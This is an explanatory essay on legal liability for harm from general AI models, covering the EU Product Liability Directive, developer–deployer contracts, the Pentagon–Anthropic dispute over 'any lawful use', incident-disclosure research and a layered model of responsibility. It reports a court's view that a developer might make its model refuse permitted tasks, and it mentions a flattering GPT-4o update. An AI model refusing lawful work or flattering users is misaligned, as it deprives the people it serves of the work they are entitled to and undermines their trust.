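OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general tool, like a telephone or a computer. A telephone company is not liable when criminals plan a robbery by phone, and a computer maker is not liable when someone types a blackmail letter on its machine. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2023, when it rejected a claim that Twitter and other platforms had aided the terrorist group ISIS. The platforms had offered ISIS the same services as everyone else.

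The comparison only partly fits the Florida State University shooting. Florida alleges that the gunman asked ChatGPT what makes a shooting national news and when the student union was busiest, and that ChatGPT explained how to operate his gun minutes before he used it. The Florida Attorney General has also announced a criminal investigation based on the chat logs. Anyone might innocently ask when a building is busy, and a search engine would probably answer, but the same question is much more alarming after a conversation about mass shootings.

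A telephone company carries its customers' words, but ChatGPT writes its side of the conversation. OpenAI also keeps control of ChatGPT after releasing it, whereas a computer maker mostly loses control of a machine when it sells it. Because OpenAI runs the model on its own servers, it can filter an answer, carry a warning from one chat to the next, close an account or replace the model for everyone. It already monitors GPT-5.4 in this way for signs of hacking. The court in Garcia's case based the alleged duty of care on this kind of ability to control a risk.

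Singhal argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) that neither a model nor a person acts alone, and that people and institutions should answer "according to their knowledge, authority, and ability to intervene". By that standard, OpenAI bears more responsibility than a telephone company for a conversation with obvious warning signs. It bears less for an isolated question that reveals nothing about the user's purpose, because it has no more reason to be suspicious than a librarian would.

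There are reasons to limit a developer's duty to notice dangerous conversations. Noticing every one would require the developer to examine all conversations, including those with lawyers' and doctors' confidential material. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the duty requires the developer to do. A harmless user loses very little if a monitor wrongly makes the model more cautious, but a mistaken report to the police could leave a novelist researching a crime story frightened for days.

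Basing liability on control could also reward developers for giving up control. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computer, where its developer can't watch, filter or correct anything. That makes the developer much more like a computer maker, although the model may be more dangerous. Courts could reduce this incentive by asking whether releasing the model without such controls was itself careless.

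### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has settled by legislation whether AI systems are products, a question the Florida court had to work out from older cases. As Singhal notes, an AI system counts as a product under the revised Product Liability Directive, and the company that provides it has the same liability as a manufacturer. The directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

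A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. The damage can include medically recognised harm to mental health. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, a court may presume either point once the claimant shows that it is likely. That could help a family that has the chat records but no access to the model.

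Under the directive, a manufacturer also can't escape liability by showing that its software was safe at release if a later update under its control made it defective. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users is the kind of change this rule would cover. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so an injured patient might be able to claim from both the clinic that adapted a model and the company that trained it. Neither could exclude its liability in its terms of use.

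Many of the harms in the American complaints would still fall outside the directive. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as a penalty for following bad tax advice. Nor does it cover discrimination alone, so an applicant whom an assistant ranks unfairly would have to sue under another law. Under the directive, information is not a product, so the Florida court's distinction between an app and its words would arise again. A court would have to decide whether a dangerous answer about medicines is defective software or merely wrong information.

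It is also unclear whether the directive will cover ChatGPT, which was on the market years before the starting date of December 2026. Harm from older products falls under the previous rules, which were written in 1985 and did not mention software. If a new model counts as a new product, ChatGPT could come under the directive with OpenAI's next release.

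## Business and government customers: who controls the use

Many people use a general model through another organisation, such as a council or a shop that has built a chatbot on it. Developers can't track what thousands of these customers do, so their contracts make the customers responsible for much of it. This is fair only if customers know how the model behaves and can change what it does in their product. A small business may lack both that knowledge and that control. Even the Pentagon objected in 2026 to how much control Anthropic kept over the department's use of Claude.

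### How a developer passes on its duties

Suppose a company that hires out tools and heaters builds a customer chatbot on a general model, using the developer's API. The developer's terms include a usage policy, which lists what nobody may do with the model. Anthropic's terms for national security customers, for instance, forbid the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Such bans are short and clear, but a developer may not notice when somebody breaks them, because at best it sees the requests and answers, not what the customer does with them. A request to match names with addresses, for example, might be for a mailing list or a surveillance programme.

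Developers allow some other uses only under certain conditions. A developer can require that a qualified person check advice on health, law or credit before anyone acts on it, and that people know they are dealing with AI. If the tool-hire company let its chatbot decide who may rent on credit, it would need someone qualified to review the decisions. The developer then doesn't have to test credit decisions for every customer, but the protection depends on how carefully the reviewer works, and a reviewer who approves 200 decisions an hour may meet the condition as worded while protecting hardly anyone.

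The developer also supplies documents on what it tested and where the model fails. EU law requires some of this information, and system cards often go further. But a system card covers the model in general or the developer's own products. The tool-hire company might learn how well the model resists hidden instructions, but not how often it confuses a heater that is safe indoors with one that is not.

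Finally, the developer monitors for forbidden uses and can block answers or close accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have described monitoring aimed mainly at severe misuse, such as hacking. A polite but wrong answer about a heater breaks no rule, so the tool-hire company will probably have to learn of it from customer complaints.

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. If a heater injures someone, the contract may determine which company ultimately pays, but it doesn't stop the injured person from suing both companies, for instance by arguing that the AI model was a defective component.

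### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused two days later.

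MeriTalk reported that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a legal label for products that might endanger government systems. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The label also bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though they may use it elsewhere. An aircraft maker could therefore let Claude edit a maintenance manual for an airline but not the same manual for the air force. The two sides disagreed about two uses, but the Pentagon lost Claude for all the others as well. Replacing a general model also takes time. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was still moving classified work to other systems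 on September 11, after the 180 days had run out.

#### Where the lawsuits stand

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sued | March 9 | March 9 |
| While the case was pending | Blocked the government's ban | Left the Pentagon's exclusion in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation upheld, 2–1 |
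| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked on October 13 for a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

A federal court majority in Washington concluded that the Pentagon had good reason to see Claude as a security risk. It found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model would refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

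Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of a bad motive, and that Hegseth did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. The full court does not appear to have decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it.

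#### Who should decide on lawful uses

The government's lawyers presented the dispute as a matter of trust. Sharon Swingle told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will still perform the task next month.

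"Any lawful use" also has a democratic argument in its favour. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and voters can remove the politicians, but Anthropic is unelected. If every supplier adds its own limits, what the armed forces can do depends partly on which company won the contract.

Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that distrusts the model can decline to buy it, a milder step that Congress requires agencies to consider first. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after labelling it a risk, which she found inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. That is good evidence about the government's motives, but a customer can want a product and still worry about who controls the next version.

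A developer also has reasons to refuse some lawful uses. An agency may lawfully hold millions of separate records, and a model could combine them into profiles of private citizens on a scale that lawmakers never considered. A developer may also know better than the buyer how often its model misidentifies people or objects, which matters a great deal if the model chooses targets. The developer has more standing to object on grounds of reliability, because that argument rests on technical knowledge. How much surveillance a country should accept is a political question on which a company has no special authority, although it is as free as anyone else to decline to help.

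The judges ruled on whether the government could shut out a company that insisted on these limits, but neither court has settled who should set them.

The reasoning of the appeals court majority in Washington could affect other developers. The majority treated a developer's continuing influence over its model as a reason to fear the supplier, whereas the court in Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies treated the company's continuing control of its chatbot as a reason to hold it responsible. A developer that gave up control to reassure a customer would also lose its means of correcting a fault.

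Most software companies can change their products after a sale, and many restrict how customers use them. For that reason, CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so it has an interest in the outcome, but a bipartisan group of 17 former officials also told the court in a brief that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

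The Pentagon has begun to use advanced models tuned for military work. Tuning a model for one customer should give that customer more say over what it refuses, though the customer still depends on whoever trains the next version. Outsiders can do little to check what either side agreed to. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

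### Who held which role in 1,901 incidents

Few customers have a dispute with their supplier before anything goes wrong, and people usually ask who was responsible after an AI system has harmed someone. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 such incidents and compared them with what the companies involved had told investors.

The study started with 9,001 incidents that three public databases had recorded since 2016. It kept those involving a company that filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both before and after the incident. A language model read the records and news articles and assigned the roles, using definitions based on the EU AI Act. In this study, a provider puts a finished system on the market under its own name. An upstream provider supplies the part that failed or caused the harm, which may be a general model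 inside another company's product.

| Role of the company | Example | Share of incidents whose type of risk it had already disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Provider only | Google, when its Gemini assistant told a student to die | 58% |
| Provider and deployer | Meta, when hackers used its support assistant to take over Instagram accounts | 38% |
| Deployer only | Amazon, when a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent | 24% |

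The student was using Gemini privately, so the incident had no deployer. Allmendinger and colleagues publish disclosure rates for each role but don't report how often one company held two roles, so readers can't tell from the study how common this is.

Deployers, who put a system to use, were also harder to identify than providers, who supply it, even with the whole record available. The researchers had a second language model repeat part of the work and measured how well the two models agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers.

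The main analysis leaves out upstream providers, and including them added only 53 incidents. That figure probably understates how often a general model was involved. The study covers only companies that file with the SEC, so it excluded OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Google's parent, Alphabet. A news story about a shop's faulty chatbot may also leave out whose model it used.

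#### What the companies left out

In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not mention the type of risk involved in its filings, either before or after the incident. Companies covered the risk in their filings for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

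Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents with no matching risk in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the researchers used a generous test for a match. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot made things up, they counted the risk as disclosed because an earlier filing had included the sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed."

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest two reasons why companies disclosed less about systems they only deployed. Deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can omit risks specific to AI. Providers can also change a system without telling the deployer, who may then not know about a new risk.

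The SEC requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, and an injury in one warehouse may be too small to affect Amazon's share price. An omission therefore doesn't prove that a company hid anything, but these filings are a poor place for the tool-hire company to look for faults in its supplier's model.

### What experts think, and the limits of both methods

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to say who should deal with AI risks. Over three anonymous rounds in late 2025, the experts rated the same 24 types of risk that Allmendinger and colleagues used to sort incidents. Between rounds, they could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings.

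The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. Those best placed to reduce a risk therefore have less reason to do so, because others suffer the harm.

Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. These can be different organisations. Only the developer can retrain a model that favours some job applicants over others, but the employer can compare the model's selection rates and stop using it. Because this division of work changes from one use to the next, a single rating for a whole type of risk can't describe it.

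Neither method shows who was at fault in a particular case. The incident study identifies who supplied and used a system, but it didn't examine their contracts, what the developer had told the deployer, or whether the deployer could have prevented the harm. It also relies on databases that miss incidents no journalist reported. The survey records informed opinion about who should act, which can't establish whether those organisations would succeed or whether giving developers more duties would make deployers less careful. Researchers would need contracts and records of what each side knew to answer these questions, and companies rarely publish them.

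### Grading responsibility by layer

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility in individual cases. Hilbert, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, argues that people make deliberate choices at every stage of building and using a model, even though nobody chooses its exact words. He compares a developer to a maker of dice, who chooses how many sides a die has and how it is weighted, but not the result of any particular throw.

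Hilbert distinguishes five layers: the goal of training, the training itself, deployment, the user's request, and care after deployment. A court would ask the same questions about each party:

1. Did it make a deliberate choice at this layer?
2. Did that choice cause the harm, and could the party have foreseen harm of this kind?
3. What share of the responsibility follows?

A party is more responsible for an output the more specifically it intended that output. A party that wanted the harmful answer is more responsible than one that knew it was likely, and a careless party is less responsible than either.

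#### A chatbot whose deployer ignored the test conditions

Suppose the tool-hire company's developer has tested its model for answering questions about products. In the tests, the chatbot could read the manufacturers' manuals, and it passed questions to staff when the manuals didn't answer them. The documentation states both conditions and gives the results with and without them.

The tool-hire company loads its sales catalogue into the chatbot instead of the manuals. It also switches off the transfer to staff, because too many customers were ending up on the phone. A man asks whether he can use a particular gas heater in his closed garage. The manual forbids indoor use, but the catalogue calls the heater "ideal for workshops". The chatbot tells him he can, and he suffers carbon monoxide poisoning.

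| Layer | Who acted | What they did | Likely effect on their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of training | Developer | Rewarded answers that people find helpful | Small, because the goal had nothing to do with heaters |
| Training and testing | Developer | Tested the model and published the conditions | Small, because it gave a clear warning |
| Deployment | Tool-hire company | Ignored both conditions | Largest |
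| User's request | Customer | Asked an ordinary question | Little or none |
| Care afterwards | Tool-hire company | Ignored two earlier complaints about heaters | Increases its share |

Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer found 3 unsafe answers per 10,000 safety questions under its own conditions and 120 per 10,000 without them. The company receives 5,000 such questions a year, so it could have expected one or two unsafe answers under those conditions. Its changes raised the number to 60, so they account for about 97% of the total.

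That doesn't make the company 97% liable. Hilbert notes that courts don't treat shares as precise probabilities, because each layer shapes the next. A court might ask why the developer let customers switch off the transfer to staff if it knew the consequences.

The developer's share of responsibility would rise if the documentation had said only "test the model for your own use", because the company would not have known that the manuals mattered. It would also rise if the developer's monitoring had shown that the transfer was off and nobody had warned the company.

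#### How far the proposal helps

The layers give a court an orderly list of decisions to examine and stop each company from blaming only the other, but they don't determine how to divide the damages. Two juries could accept every row of the table, and one could still divide the damages 70–30 and the other 95–5. Hilbert's central idea, intention, is also less useful than he suggests. People make choices at every layer, so intention alone can't distinguish the parties. Most of the difference between them comes from what each could foresee, which courts already consider.

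Hilbert's grading would also tend to favour developers of the most general models. A developer that trains a model for general use has no specific intention about heaters, so it would usually bear a smaller share of responsibility than the customer that deployed the model. But the experts in the survey gave such developers the highest responsibility. Hilbert partly corrects for this by holding developers responsible for foreseeable kinds of harm, even if they did not foresee the particular answer. Language models are well known to invent facts, so a developer could hardly claim that a false answer about a product was unforeseeable.

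Hilbert's most useful suggestions are about proof. The poisoned man can't inspect the model and may not know that the company ignored the test conditions. Hilbert would have courts presume that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company showed that it had taken adequate care. For dividing the cost among several companies, he points to US law on polluted land, under which each contributor pays its share and has to prove any claim that it owes less. The developer and the tool-hire company would then have a reason to produce their records. Hilbert has given expert evidence in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, which may make him more optimistic about what courts can work out.

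### What customers know and can change

| Duty passed to the customer | What it needs | What it usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to permitted uses | Control over its staff and product | Good control over staff, less over what the public types |
| Test the system for its own use | Realistic questions and a model that stays the same | The questions, but not always notice of updates |
| Warn people about risks | Test results for similar uses | General scores |
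| Correct faults | The power to change the system | Control of instructions and connected documents, but not of the model |

The tool-hire company had what it needed to avoid the accident. It knew that it rented out gas heaters, it had read the developer's conditions, and it could have loaded the manuals. Such duties belong with the customer because the developer can't know what every business sells.

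The position changes if the developer hasn't published those results, because the company can't run enough tests to be sure of finding a rare fault, just as a small employer has too few applicants to detect a biased assistant. If 1.2% of answers are unsafe and the company tries 100 safety questions, it has about a 30% chance of seeing no unsafe answer at all. A contract that requires a small business to do its own testing therefore gives the job to the party less able to do it, unless the developer shares what it knows. The AI Act doesn't always require the developer to do so.

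Updates further weaken a customer's position because they can make its test results out of date. The customer can keep using an old version, but only until the developer retires it. The Pentagon, which fears unwelcome changes, could move to other suppliers at considerable cost. A tool-hire company could also switch, but it would have to test the new model from scratch and would probably get similar terms.

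Developers could fix much of this without knowing every use. They could notify customers before a model changes, publish test results for common arrangements such as a chatbot that answers from manuals, and warn customers when they switch off a safeguard that the tests relied on. These steps would not make the developer responsible for choosing the right heater manual. A customer that ignored the warning would also find it much harder to blame the model.
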